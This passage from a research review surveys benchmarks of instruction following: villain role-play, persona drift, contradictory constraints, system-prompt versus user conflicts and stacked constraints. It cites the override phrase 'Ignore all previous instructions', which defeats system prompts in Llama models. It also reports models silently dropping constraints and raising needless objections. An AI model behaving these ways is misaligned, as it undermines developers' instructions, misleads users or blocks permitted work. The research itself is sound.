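| Villains, such as Joffrey Baratheon | 2.62 |

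The largest drop comes between flawed heroes and egoists, so models already struggled when a character was merely selfish. In one scene, the fairy queen Maeve tries to get into the tower of King Erawan. Both are schemers, and in the original novel she changes shape to seduce him. Claude Opus 4.1 turned the scene into a shouting match with insults and threats, and the judge deducted 16 points. GLM-4.6 wrote a tense exchange of hints and lost 8 points. GLM-4.6 also played villains best overall, although it ranked only tenth on a leaderboard of general chat ability.

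Yi and colleagues blame safety training, which teaches models to be honest and considerate. Among villains, hypocrisy and deceit drew some of the heaviest penalties, at 3.55 and 3.54. But "loyal" had an average penalty of 3.43 among the paragons, higher than the 3.33 for "cruel" among villains, and models aren't trained to avoid loyalty. Francis Begbie from *Trainspotting* and Rat from *The Way of Shadows* are both violent, domineering and manipulative, yet Begbie's penalty was 1.29 and Rat's was 3.86, perhaps because models have seen more writing about Begbie.

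Safety training aside, deceit may be harder to write because the writer has to keep track of what the character knows, what she says and what she wants the other person to believe. Comparing the same model before and after safety training would help separate these explanations. The judge was also a language model, and a model that has trouble playing a schemer may have trouble judging whether one is played well.

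### Drifting out of role

Persona drift is the gradual loss of a role over a conversation. It is a special case of the decline in instruction following over many turns, in which the role gives way to the model's usual manner. Choi, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents*, studied nine models and found more drift in larger ones. The model's usual manner can also shift. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a study in which LLaMA-2-70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself.

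*Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) reports the longest test. Seven models played eight fictional characters, including HAL 9000 and Michael Scott, in dialogues of more than 100 rounds. Half the dialogues were interviews about the character, and half were ordinary requests, such as for recipes and travel plans. The researchers cut each dialogue at ten points and asked the same test questions at each. A judge also rated every reply for the character's knowledge, style and consistency. Its ratings agreed reasonably well with one researcher's (a kappa of 0.65).

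All three ratings fell over time, and they fell further when the user asked for help with tasks. On personality questions, the models moved away from the characters and towards the answers they gave with no role. The dialogues fit easily within the models' context windows, so the models still had the role description.

At the start of the dialogues, models assigned a role followed general instructions less well than models without one. In the interview dialogues, this gap closed as the models gradually stopped keeping to the role. A benchmark that measured only helpfulness would therefore have scored the loss of the role as an improvement.

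Drift is hard to measure by asking the model about its role. Before each turn, *SPASM* (2026) asks the model fixed questions about the persona and compares the answers with the original ones. It does this in a separate call so that the questions can't disturb the conversation. But Leins and colleagues cite earlier findings that models can answer consistently about a persona when asked directly, even as their spontaneous behaviour drifts from it. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) reports a similar split in long-running agents. When an agent lost the system-level instruction that set its role, it stopped speaking as the persona, even though the persona was still present in the conversation.

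Leins and colleagues instead measured behaviour in newer models. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open models each played a student with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) telling a friend about the school day. Four judges, who did not see the role description, rated 18 symptoms after every four turns in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns each. The researchers then compared several ways to keep the model in role.

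| What the model received during the conversation | Reduction in drift |
|---|---|
| A two-sentence reminder of the role | 22–27% |
| The whole role description again | 35–38% |
| Instructions about the particular behaviours that had changed | 87% |

No method removed the drift completely. Sending the reminder or description only after the ratings showed drift worked no better than sending it on a fixed schedule, so monitoring seems more useful for finding out what to correct than for deciding when to correct it.

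The 87 percent is probably too favourable. A monitoring model wrote those instructions from the judges' ratings, and the same judges then measured the result. The target was the student's behaviour in the first four turns, so any later change counted as drift, even though a real student might fidget while describing a dull lesson and then concentrate fully when talking about a group project she enjoyed.

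## Contradictory constraints: what models do and what they should do

CFBench's example of a contradictory constraint is a request for a five-character quatrain that is 1,000 words long. A five-character quatrain is a classical Chinese poem with four lines of five characters each, 20 characters in all, so every response breaks at least one of the two requirements.

Zhang and colleagues call conditions contradictory only if they are mutually exclusive. They report that such conditions are common in logs of real queries and easy to overlook. Some contradictions probably arise when people reuse old prompts, for example by adding "at least 120 words" to a page of instructions that already includes "at most 80 words".

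In *LSRIF*, Ren and colleagues use a looser definition, which covers constraints that are merely hard to satisfy together, including some that a skilled writer can meet. For example, it is hard to be both formal and funny, but this notice is both: "The Committee regrets to announce the loss of the biscuits. Members who wish to confess may do so in writing." Its humor comes from its formality, so the two constraints are in tension but not contradictory.

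Other conflicts depend on how a vague word is read. *ConInstruct*, the benchmark of conflicting instructions, gives "150–200 words" and "must be brief" as an example of an ambiguous conflict. An email of that length is brief for a legal complaint but long for a dinner invitation. The benchmark's annotators revised such pairs because "brief" sets no clear limit.

| | Example | Can one response meet both? |
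|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | A five-character quatrain of 1,000 words | No |
| Tension | Formal but funny | Yes, with skill |
| Vague clash | Brief, and 150 to 200 words | It depends what the user means by "brief" |

Two constraints contradict each other if no possible response satisfies both, and are only in tension if at least one does. Contradiction is easy to prove for word counts and much harder for style. In one of *ConInstruct*'s examples of a conflict, a text must have a formal tone and include the phrase "Hey buddy, this is gonna be awesome!" But a formal letter can quote the phrase, as in "Your advertisement begins 'Hey buddy, this is gonna be awesome!', which our members considered unsuitable." Another example combines a neutral tone with the sentence "This is the worst decision ever made." A news report could attribute that sentence to a critic and stay neutral.

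Models sometimes satisfy seemingly contradictory constraints in ways their graders did not anticipate. In one of Vasileva's tests, a puzzle required a numbered list while another constraint banned digits. Some models wrote "one. Mouse, two. Rabbit", which satisfies both. Her program recognized only digits as list numbers, so it marked the list wrong. An audit of the checking programs found 126 failures of this kind.

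### Can models spot a contradiction?

To build *ConInstruct*, the researchers wrote 100 simple requests for things like an email or a travel plan, and had GPT-4o add constraints on content, keywords, phrases, length, format and style. GPT-4o then wrote new constraints that conflicted with the existing ones, and annotators corrected the results. Six of the nine types of conflict are between constraints of the same type, such as two lengths or two styles, and the other three are between different types, such as a phrase and a style. Adding one conflict at a time produced 864 conflicting requests.

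The researchers asked 18 models whether each request contained constraints that no response could satisfy together. The 100 requests without added conflicts served as controls. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest average F1 score, 91.5 percent, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 87.3 percent. For this test, the formula is:

F1 = 2 × caught / (2 × caught + missed + false alarms)

A model that always answers "conflict" scores 67 percent when half the requests contain conflicts. Gemini 1.5 Flash did little better, averaging 67.1 percent.

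Two of the nine types concern style. In one, two style constraints conflict, such as a formal and an informal tone, or writing for laypersons and for experts. In the other, a required phrase conflicts with a style. For both types, the table gives the F1 score and, calculated from it, the share of conflicts caught and the number of false alarms. For example, catching all 100 style conflicts and raising 26 false alarms gives Claude Sonnet 4.5's score of 88.5 percent, since 200 / (200 + 26) is 0.885.

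| Model | Two styles: F1 | Caught | Phrase against style: F1 | Caught | False alarms per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.1 | 96% | 85.3 | 83% | 8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 93.1 | 95% | 73.6 | 66% | 9 |
| GPT-4o | 89.8 | 92% | 76.1 | 73% | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.5 | 100% | 83.6 | 99% | 26 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 85.4 | 76% | 54.5 | 39% | 2 |

These models differ more in how readily they report a conflict than their F1 scores suggest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 missed almost no conflicts but objected to a quarter of the requests that had none. Qwen2.5-32B almost never objected to a request without a conflict, but it missed most of the conflicts between a phrase and a style.

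All the models except Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught clearly fewer of the phrase conflicts. A clash between a phrase and a tone may be harder to notice than one between "formal" and "informal", because the model first has to work out the phrase's tone. But the models may have been right to see no contradiction in some of the "missed" conflicts, because a writer could satisfy those requests by quoting the phrase.

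### Do they tell the user?

When the same researchers asked models to carry out conflicting requests, the models mostly did so without mentioning the conflict. The researchers used GPT-4o to sort 3,600 responses from six models by whether the response ignored the conflict, asked the user to clarify, or pointed out the conflict and resolved it. GPT-4o's labels matched human labels in 98 percent of a sample of 400 responses.

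When a request contained one or two conflicts, GPT-4o answered without mentioning them 97.5 percent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, but it mentioned a conflict in only 45 percent of cases: it asked for clarification in 36 percent and resolved the conflict openly in 9 percent.

Some models were more likely to acknowledge a conflict when a request contained more of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet acknowledged a conflict in 32 percent of requests with one or two conflicts and 64 percent of those with five or six. Qwen2.5-32B did not improve in this way. It hardly ever mentioned a conflict while carrying out a request, even though, when asked directly, it identified nearly every request with more than two conflicts as conflicting.

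Inability to recognize contradictions is therefore not the main obstacle, at least for obvious ones. A model asked directly whether constraints conflict has been told to compare them, but it can start on an ordinary request without doing so.

Newer models also rarely mention subtler conflicts. *VCIFBench* (Xu, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested ten video-capable models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 100 requests about short videos. Each request contained two or three constraints that were reasonable individually but impossible to satisfy together, and removing any one made the rest possible. For example, a response about a cooking video had to mention the visible ingredients, but every substantive noun phrase had to refer to a person or a utensil.

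Only 60 of the 1,000 responses stated that the requirements conflicted, and 54 of those identified every constraint involved. For 65 of the 100 requests, no response mentioned the conflict. The detection rate was lowest, at 2 percent, when a request required something specific but excluded the category it belongs to (for example, "mention the dog" and "don't mention animals"). It was highest, at 10 percent, when a request required copying text exactly but also required an alphabet or capitalization that made exact copying impossible.

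Xu and colleagues also read 152 responses that were well written and described the video accurately, so poor vision or poor writing could not explain the result. Only nine showed any awareness of the conflict. In eight of these, the model proposed a way to fix the request, and in the other it refused to continue.

Seven of the ten models were small or mid-sized open ones, so the 6 percent average probably understates what the strongest models can do. One instance of GPT-5.6 wrote the conflicts and another reviewed them, so a few requests may have a solution that neither instance found. But a great many requests would have to be solvable to explain 940 responses without a warning.

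### Which constraint gives way?

A model that answers a prompt with contradictory constraints has to break at least one of them. *ConInstruct* tested whether order matters by placing the new constraint either before or after the one it contradicted. Models were more likely to follow whichever came later. The test covered conflicts of content, keywords and phrases, so it doesn't show whether models also favor the later of two conflicting tones.

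Following the later constraint often makes sense because people correct themselves as they go, as in "Make it 300 words. Actually, 100 is enough." It makes less sense when the order is accidental, such as when several people have edited a prompt. Order seems to matter much less when the constraints don't contradict each other. In Vasileva's main experiment, which used compatible constraints in random order, a constraint's position had almost no relation to whether models met it.

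Her benchmark, the Constraint Saturation Evaluation, also includes 444 requests that no response can satisfy. One bans the letter "e" and requires the word "telephone". Another requires three sentences whose first letters spell a five-letter word. Fifteen models answered these requests and met 28.2 percent of the constraints, as measured by 55,645 automated checks.

Vasileva draws three rules from the direct contradictions: models tend to include a specific word rather than avoid a letter, follow a prohibition rather than a requirement, and use sentence patterns that resemble natural prose. For two further pairs, she suggests that models kept the constraint for which they had done more planning. But a simpler pattern is that, in all five pairs in this table, models kept the constraint that was easier to follow when it was the only one in a request.

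| Constraint that survived | Met in the conflict | Met when alone | Constraint that gave way | Met in the conflict | Met when alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Include given words | 73–100% | 98% | Avoid a given letter | 0–7% | 47% |
| Use no digits | 84–91% | 99% | Include numbers with a given sum | 0% | 49% |
| Alternate sentence lengths | 56% | 87% | Change sentence length steadily in one direction | 7% | 52% |
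| Start each sentence with the last word of the one before | 62% | 86% | Never repeat a word | 2% | 47% |
| Solve an ordering puzzle about animals with "r" in their names | 33% | 65% | Avoid the letter "r" | 7% | 47% |

The models may not have been prioritizing one constraint over the other. A model that often fails to avoid a letter even without a conflict will also fail when it has to write "telephone", so the required word appears even if the model didn't prioritize it. Vasileva points out that the last two rows are based on only three requests each.

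This explanation also resolves an apparent disagreement between the studies. In Vasileva's test, responses followed a ban on digits over a requirement to include numbers, but in *VCIFBench*, they followed the positive requirement over the prohibition in 23 of 25 clear cases. Writing an essay without digits is easy, and so is mentioning something visible in a video. Vasileva's results also show that neither kind of constraint always takes priority, since responses included the required word despite the ban on a letter.

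Vasileva's test didn't cover tone, but if the same pattern holds there, a model asked to be both formal and casual will probably drift towards its usual tone, whether that is closer to formal or casual. The user could then mistake the model's habit for a decision about the request.

### When the developer and the user disagree

Contradictory constraints can also come from different parties. A bank may require a formal tone in the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions to the model, and a customer may then write, "Talk to me like a mate." The customer can't see the bank's instruction, so they can't know that the two conflict.

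Balp-Straffon and colleagues tested eight open models on 41 pairs of opposite instructions, including formal and casual tone, direct and hedged answers, and first and third person. They put one instruction in the system prompt and its opposite in the user's message, then swapped them. Without a conflict, the models followed the instructions at least 94 percent of the time, so the difficulty of the instructions can't explain much of how the models behaved when the instructions conflicted. Llama-3.1-8B followed the system prompt in only 10 percent of conflicts, while the highest rate for any model was 96 percent.

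The system prompt comes first, so models might disregard it merely because they tend to follow the later of two conflicting instructions. To separate the effect of order from that of authority, the researchers also put both instructions in a single user message. Compared with that control, moving an instruction into the system prompt raised Gemma-4-31B's compliance with it by 45 percentage points and gpt-oss-20b's by 20, but lowered Llama-3.1-8B's by 29. Llama therefore gave an instruction less weight when it came from the developer, although a system prompt is meant to give it more.

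The user's wording also mattered. When a message began "Ignore all previous instructions", the two Llama models followed the system prompt at most 2 percent of the time. The models that gave the system prompt more weight showed no comparable drop.

Few responses mentioned the conflict between instructions. Gemma-3-27B mentioned it in 34.3 percent of cases and Gemma-4-E4B in 15.2 percent, while the other six models ranged from 0.3 to 6.3 percent. Models that mentioned a conflict did not necessarily resolve it in the developer's favour. For Gemma-3-27B, putting an instruction in the system prompt made almost no difference to whether the model followed it, possibly because its input format merges the system prompt into the user's message.

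Other signs of authority can influence a model more than the system prompt does. *Who is In Charge?* (Zeng, 2025) compared system prompts with instructions attributed to a majority of professionals. It used the internal calculations of Llama-3.1-8B to estimate how much each of two conflicting instructions contributed to the first word of the response. The system prompt contributed at least as much as the user's instruction in 6.5 percent of cases, while the majority's instruction contributed at least as much as its rival in 71 percent. The test used one small model and covered instructions about language, length and keywords, but not tone.

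As Zeng notes, OpenAI's 2024 Model Spec gives developers' messages priority over users'. By that standard, the bank's chatbot should stay formal, and it doesn't need to ask the customer's permission. But a tone set in a system prompt can be a rule or a starting point. The bank may require formality for legal reasons, or it may have written "be formal" without considering customers who dislike it. Only the bank knows which. Developers can prevent this problem by stating in the system prompt whether users may change the tone.

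### Should a model ask?

*ConInstruct* treats a request for clarification as the best reaction to a contradiction, because it is open about the problem and leaves the decision to the user. The argument has four premises:

1. If two constraints contradict each other, every answer gives up at least one of them.
2. The request doesn't show which one the user would rather give up.
3. The user can settle the matter.
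4. A question costs the user less than a wrong guess does.

Suppose a curator asks for a museum card about the moon with at most 80 words and at least 120. The display holds only 80, and the 120-word minimum is left over from an old prompt. If the model writes 120 words without mentioning the conflict, she might discover that the text doesn't fit only after printing the card. The model could prevent this by asking her which limit to follow.

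Contradictory constraints by definition can't all be satisfied, but a model can see a contradiction where there is none. Someone who asks for a formal but funny notice doesn't want to hear that they must choose. *ConInstruct* tested a prompt that told models to look for conflicts, ask about any they found, and otherwise carry out the request. The prompt worked on real conflicts but also led models to ask many needless questions.

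| Model | Asked about a real conflict, no prompt | Asked about a real conflict, with prompt | Asked when there was no conflict, with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 96% | 40% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 96% | 53% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 82% | 28% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2% | 84% | 22% |

These figures look worse given that most requests contain no contradiction. Suppose one request in 20 contains one. Out of 1,000 requests, GPT-4o with this prompt would ask 48 useful questions and 380 needless ones. Even at DeepSeek-R1's false-alarm rate of 8 percent, a model would ask 76 needless questions. All four models in the table date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at telling a contradiction from a tension. But a model needs a very low false-alarm rate for most of its questions to be useful.

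When constraints contradict each other, the model can often make a reasonable guess about which one the user cares about more. A later message can correct an earlier one, and some constraints look more deliberate than others. Someone who names an exact verse form probably cares about the form, while "1,000 words" could be a typing error. The model should still tell the user that it has guessed.

The third premise fails when nobody is there to answer. If a shop generates 5,000 product descriptions overnight, getting the same question back each time doesn't help. The model would do better to follow one constraint consistently and record which one it dropped.

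Whether the fourth premise holds depends on the stakes. Let p be the chance that the model guesses wrong, r the cost of redoing the work, h the further harm if the user doesn't notice the problem, n the cost of reading a short note about the conflict, and q the cost of answering a question. If a note always alerts the user, the expected costs are:

- Answer silently: p(r + h)
- Answer with a note: pr + n
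- Ask first: q

Adding a note is better than saying nothing whenever n is less than ph. This is usually true, because a note takes seconds to read and an unnoticed mistake can end up in print. Asking is better than adding a note only if q is less than pr + n. Suppose the model is as likely to guess wrong as right, a question takes one minute of the user's time, and a note takes a tenth of a minute. If the task is a short poem that takes a minute to redo, answering with a note takes 0.6 minutes on average, which is less than asking. If the task is a report that takes an hour to redo, answering with a note takes 30.1 minutes on average, so the model should ask.

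The argument therefore supports telling the user about a real contradiction in nearly every case, but asking first only when a wrong answer would have serious consequences or be hard to undo. *ConInstruct*, by contrast, ranks asking the user above resolving the contradiction and telling the user, regardless of the task. For short texts, a model can also write both versions. A user may find it easier to choose between a formal and a casual invitation after seeing both than when asked in the abstract.

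### Grading a request that no response can meet

An ordinary checklist gives misleading scores on contradictory requests. Suppose the curator's request has five constraints: at most 80 words, at least 120 words, use of the word "shadow", a cheerful tone and language suited to a six-year-old. The table compares three responses using CSR, the share of constraints met, and ISR, which is 1 only if the response meets them all.

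| Response | CSR | ISR | What the model did about the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 75-word text that meets the other three constraints | 0.8 | 0 | Ignored it |
| The same text with a note about the two limits | 0.8 at most | 0 | Resolved it openly |
| "Would you like at most 80 words or at least 120?" | 0.2 | 0 | Asked |

No response can get full marks under CSR. CSR also ranks the responses badly, because the answer that drops a constraint without saying so scores at least as well as the one that includes a note, and the response that asks a question scores 0.2 only because it is shorter than 80 words. CFBench's priority score, PSR, can reach 1 if the dropped constraint is secondary and the response meets enough of the others, but it would give the same credit with or without the note.

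A note about the conflict can even lower the score. If the grader counts the note, the second response may exceed 80 words, and a sentence about conflicting limits isn't written for a six-year-old. Vasileva had a similar problem with ordinary requests. Some models wrote an essay without the letter "j" and then added a note saying they had avoided "j", which made the program fail the response. Notes like this caused 65 percent of the scoring errors in an early audit. In later tests, she had models put the answer between tags and checked only the tagged text. The same separation would let a model explain a conflict without the explanation breaking any constraints.

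The scores matter more if developers train models on them. *LSRIF* includes contradictory constraints among its soft types, and it averages the verdicts on constraints that apply together. For two contradictory constraints, the average is 0.5 if the model follows one of them and 0 if it asks a question that satisfies neither. Training on this average would teach a model to follow one constraint without mentioning the conflict, unless something else in the reward favours telling the user. Such training might partly explain why models seldom mention conflicts they can recognize, but none of these studies tested that.

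Contradictions can also get into a benchmark by accident. While checking their ordinary requests, Xu and colleagues found some that required an exact word incompatible with the language of the response, and they removed or repaired them. If 5 percent of a benchmark's requests contain such a contradiction, no model can have a true ISR above 95 percent, and a higher score would indicate grading errors.

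Some researchers instead grade what the model does about the contradiction. Their methods measure different things:

| Study | What the grader records | What that leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| *ConInstruct* | Whether the response ignores the conflict, asks about it or resolves it openly | Whether the resolution was sensible |
| *VCIFBench* | Whether the response states the conflict and identifies every constraint involved | Needless warnings about requests without a conflict |
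| Vasileva | Which constraints the response meets | Whether the model noticed the conflict |
| Balp-Straffon and colleagues | Whether the system prompt or the user wins, and whether the response mentions the conflict | Whether the user would know what to do next |

CFBench includes 227 contradictory constraints in its ordinary scores. Zhang and colleagues report that many of the eight leading models they compared struggled with this type. Their checklists describe an ideal answer, so they could include a check for whether the response points out the contradiction. A low score would then mean that the model missed it. If the checklist instead has a separate check for each side of the contradiction, a low score is unavoidable. Comparing models on this type therefore requires reading the individual checks first.

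A better checklist for the museum card would keep the three ordinary checks but replace the two word-limit checks with one for whether the text keeps to either limit and one for whether the response tells the user that it can't keep to both. The answer without the note would then get 4 out of 5, and the answer with it would get 5. If the model asks a question, the grader would have to supply the curator's reply and grade the card that follows, deducting for the delay if the task was small. The benchmark would also need requests whose constraints are in tension but can both be met, such as the formal but funny notice, where a warning or a question would count against the model.

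## Several constraints at once and over a conversation

Models often fail to meet every constraint in a request even when the constraints are compatible, and much of the reason is arithmetic. A model that meets each of eight constraints 90 percent of the time, with independent failures, will meet all eight in only 0.9⁸, or about 43 percent, of requests. If p₁ to pₖ are the rates for k different constraints, the general formula is:

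P(all k met) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

To meet all eight in 90 percent of requests, the model would need a rate of 98.7 percent on each.

The result depends heavily on the failures being independent. At the same 90 percent rate, the model would meet all eight constraints in 90 percent of requests if its failures always occurred together, but in only 20 percent if no response failed more than one constraint.

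### A test with up to twelve constraints

Vasileva designed her Constraint Saturation Evaluation to measure this decline. The test uses one to twelve constraints, which she drew from 36 types and a program checks. The constraints in longer lists were no harder individually, so harder constraints can't explain the results.

The average rate at which models met a single constraint fell steadily as the number of constraints, k, increased:

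rate = 72.0% × 0.922ᵏ⁻¹

She fitted this curve to requests with up to eight constraints, and it predicted the rates for nine to twelve to within 0.2 percentage points on average. With eight constraints, models met each one about 41 percent of the time but met all eight in only 5.7 percent of requests. GPT-5.5, the strongest model, met every constraint in less than half of requests once there were seven constraints, and Claude 4.7 Opus once there were six. Twelve of the 15 models fell below half at three or fewer.

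Vasileva also measured whether responses that failed one constraint tended to fail another, using a correlation that is 0 if the failures are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. The average was 0.067, so failures were nearly independent. The highest correlations were between constraints that depend on the same feature of the text. For example, acrostics and sentence counts had a correlation of 0.50, because a response with the wrong number of sentences often fails both.

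The formula doesn't work on averages taken over many models, partly because these averages mix strong and weak models. Raising 41 percent to the eighth power gives 0.08 percent, far below the actual 5.7 percent. If half the models met each constraint 80 percent of the time and the other half never did, the average would be 40 percent, but the models would meet all eight constraints in 8.4 percent of requests.

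Some failures are also not independent, because a model that reaches its output limit before finishing its answer can fail many constraints at once. When Vasileva raised Claude 4.7 Opus's output limit from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens, the model rose from tenth place to second. Part of the measured decline for reasoning models may therefore come from the output limit.

She tried three remedies, each on three models. Telling the model to plan first didn't help. Having it check and revise its answer moved GPT-5.5's 50 percent point from seven constraints to eight. Generating five answers and counting a success if at least one met every constraint helped more. Even so, the largest gains were 22 to 24 percentage points, short of the 51 to 54 that independent attempts would have given, because models tended to repeat the same failure on the same request.

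### What people ask for

The requests in WildIFEval, a benchmark by Lior and colleagues, are closer to ordinary use than a request for an acrostic with alternating sentence lengths and no digits. They come from the opening messages of conversations people had with chatbots on a public website in 2023. Lior and colleagues removed messages that were toxic, about code or not in English, and kept those that a model rated most likely to contain constraints. GPT-4o then split each of the 7,523 requests into separate constraints, an average of 3.25 per request.

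Users most often specified what the response should include, avoid or emphasize. Constraints on how to edit an existing text were the rarest of the eight types. Tone and role were separate types, and users combined them slightly more often than expected by chance. They rarely combined either with a constraint on format.

The 14 models did worst on length constraints, followed by format, and tended to do well on emphasis. Many of the failures involved exact lengths, such as a script of 300 words. DeepSeek-v3 graded every constraint, including the word counts, so some of these failures may be its own counting errors. Some constraints also mix types. For example, "Keep the literature review concise and academic" counts as a length constraint, although "academic" is about style.

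As requests included more constraints, models fully satisfied fewer requests but met individual constraints about as often. This differs from Vasileva's test, in which each added constraint made the others harder to meet. Real users' constraints may fit together better than random ones, since someone who asks for a poem about a nervous puppy, with its black spots and some dialogue from its new family, probably has a single poem in mind.

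### One voice, several checks

One request in WildIFEval asks the model to act as a yoga coach and correct a student's posture. It has five constraints: act as a yoga coach, speak directly to the student, sound professional and encouraging, cover the three listed mistakes, and mention no others. The first three all depend on the voice the model adopts. If the model adopts a voice that satisfies all three in 90 percent of its responses, it will meet them together 90 percent of the time. If they were independent and each were met 90 percent of the time, it would meet all three only 73 percent of the time. But if the model writes an article about posture instead, it may miss all three.

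Vasileva's test can't show how common this is because it excluded tone and other constraints that a program can't check. But she found that constraints fail together when they depend on the same feature. Tone, audience and role all affect the voice, so soft constraints may be linked more closely than most of the constraints she tested. In WildIFEval, models ranked very similarly on role and style constraints, but their ranking on role had little in common with their rankings on most other types. This suggests that role and style constraints require a shared skill, though it doesn't show that models fail at both in the same responses.

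*COMPLEXIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides figures for a rough check. It tests 14 models on two sets of conversations. One set has one to three constraints per conversation, each checked by a program, and the other has checklists of up to 20 items, mostly soft requirements such as keeping a persona. Only the last response is graded, and it must satisfy constraints from the whole conversation.

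| Set | Fewest constraints | All met | Most constraints | All met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program-checked | 1 | 33.4% | 3 | 12.5% |
| Checklists | 1 to 3 | 75.7% | 15 to 20 | 28.3% |

Success fell by the same proportion in both sets, but the drop took far more checklist items because models met each item much more often. They met 90.6 percent of the items, and conversations averaged 6.8 items each. If failures were independent, models would have met every item in about 51 percent of conversations. They actually did so in 64.5 percent on average, so failures were somewhat concentrated in certain conversations.

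A shared voice could cause this bunching, but so could other things. Some conversations are harder than others, and short checklists raise the average. Each judge also graded all of a conversation's judged items in one call, so its grade for one item could have influenced its grade for the next. A better test would grade tone, audience and role separately and measure how often they fail in the same response.

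A voice can also make other constraints harder to meet. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) compares responses to the same program-checked constraints with and without a persona, after removing conflicting combinations. The persona reduced compliance, more for some types of constraint than for others. A model playing a lighthouse keeper who loves long stories could easily exceed an 80-word limit, even though a good writer could meet the limit in that voice.

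### Are soft constraints easier?

In ComplexIF, models met 90.6 percent of the checklist items but only 37.5 percent of the constraints in the program-checked set. This gap could mean that models are better at soft constraints, that the judges are lenient, or that the checklist items are easier.

The choice of constraints seems to explain much of the difference. The program-checked set takes its constraints from IFBench, a successor to IFEval with more unusual rules, such as placing a keyword at an exact position. The checklists contain more ordinary requirements, some of them hard constraints, since programs decided 2,044 of the 10,003 items. About 90 percent of the judged items passed and the overall rate was 90.6 percent, so the program-checked items must have passed at a roughly similar rate. Even if every judged item had passed, the program-checked items would have needed a 54 percent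 pass rate to reach that overall figure. Models therefore met ordinary hard constraints far more often than the unusual ones.

Lenient judging may account for some of the rest. Xu and colleagues had three models judge the same responses. On average, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 68.1 percent of conversations, GPT-OSS 120B passed 64.3 percent and GPT-5.5 passed 61.2 percent. Any two judges agreed on 94 to 96 percent of items, but on the judged items their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.53 to 0.64 because nearly everything passed. The differences between judges are small compared with the gap, although all three could be too lenient in the same way.

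WildIFEval used one judge to grade all its constraints, and models still did worse on length than on emphasis, so that difference can't come from grading one with a program and the other with a judge. But the same judge can still be more lenient about some constraints. Almost any relevant answer gives some emphasis to the right subject, while a 340-word text clearly fails a request for 300 words.

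Models probably meet everyday soft constraints more often than exact counts. How much more often is unclear, because a fair comparison would need hard and soft constraints that are equally demanding. For example, it would be fairer to compare "sound friendly" with "at most 200 words" than with a requirement to put a keyword in an exact position.

### As the conversation continues

People often add or change constraints during a conversation. AdvancedIF, a benchmark that Meta built with the data company Surge AI in 2025, tests this with prompts and checklists written by people. Surge AI sells evaluation data and has an interest in promoting the benchmark, but its examples show what such conversations require (Surge AI, 2025). In one, a user plans a weekend in Florida. She later mentions that she is pregnant, asks for a massage, moves a museum visit and corrects the time of a dinner reservation.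 She also asks not to stay out past 8pm, then explains that she wants to be back at the hotel by then. The drive takes 40 minutes, so the plan must have her leaving town by 7:20.

In another example, the system prompt describes a fitness coach with a "bubbly personality" who uses at most two emojis per response and no exclamation marks. The two hard constraints restrict the easiest ways to sound bubbly. The user mentions a torn knee ligament and in the next message asks for a plan to "look ripped" for a wedding in two months. A good response has to account for the injury as well as keep the bubbly voice.

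*SEQUOR* tests much longer conversations. It has 1,400 simulated conversations of 50 turns each, with constraints taken from real chats. A response counts as correct only if it meets every constraint in force at that turn. The table shows how much accuracy fell between the first turn and the last.

| Constraints | Average of 11 models | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|
| One, given at the start | 26% | At most 12% |
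| Three, given at the start | 38% | 25% |
| One at the start, two added later | 63% | 40% |
| Added or replaced at random | 27% | 9% |

The 63 percent drop overstates the harm of adding constraints gradually, because those conversations start with one constraint and end with three. However, once all three applied, models did worse than when they received all three at the start. They may have trouble retaining the older constraints or combining them with the new ones.

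When a new constraint replaced an old one, accuracy returned to about its first-turn level and then fell again, usually faster than at the start. Models can therefore still follow a new constraint late in a long conversation, but they seem to have trouble keeping to it over many replies, much as they drift out of a role.

SEQUOR provides less evidence about the softest constraints because it excludes constraints on which judges often disagreed, as well as constraints on content. Its results cover style rules, formats, language and numbers, but they don't show whether models maintain a cheerful tone for longer than they obey a word limit.

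ComplexIF found no such decline between four and ten turns in its program-checked set. Models met a constraint from the first message as often as one from the last. Its conversations are much shorter than SEQUOR's, which may explain the difference, but the source of the earlier replies may also matter. In ComplexIF, a strong model had already written them, and the tested model wrote only the last reply. In SEQUOR, each model continued from its own replies, so if it wrote a polite reply when asked to be snarky, it could imitate that mistake in later turns. Running the same conversations both ways would show how much the source of the earlier replies affects the results.

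### The latest scores

ComplexIF has the most recent results, from November 2026. These are the best scores on each benchmark:

| Benchmark | Date of results | Best model | Score | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ComplexIF, checklists | November 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.5% | Every item, in the last response |
| ComplexIF, program-checked | November 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.4% | All 1 to 3 constraints, in the last response |
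| Constraint Saturation Evaluation | August 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 64.2% | All 1 to 12 constraints in a request |
| SEQUOR, random changes | May 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Above 70% | All constraints in force at a given turn |
| WildIFEval | 2025 | DeepSeek-v3 | 70–75% | Every constraint in a request |

For AdvancedIF, LLM Stats, a website that collects benchmark results, lists only two models. The higher score is 85.0 percent, for Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1.

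These scores can't show which benchmark is harder or how much models improved from one year to the next, because the benchmarks differ in the number and kind of constraints and in the models they test. ComplexIF tests five closed models from Anthropic and Google and nine open ones. It uses GPT-5.5, which scored highest on Vasileva's test, only as a judge. Anthropic and Google have since released stronger models than those in ComplexIF.

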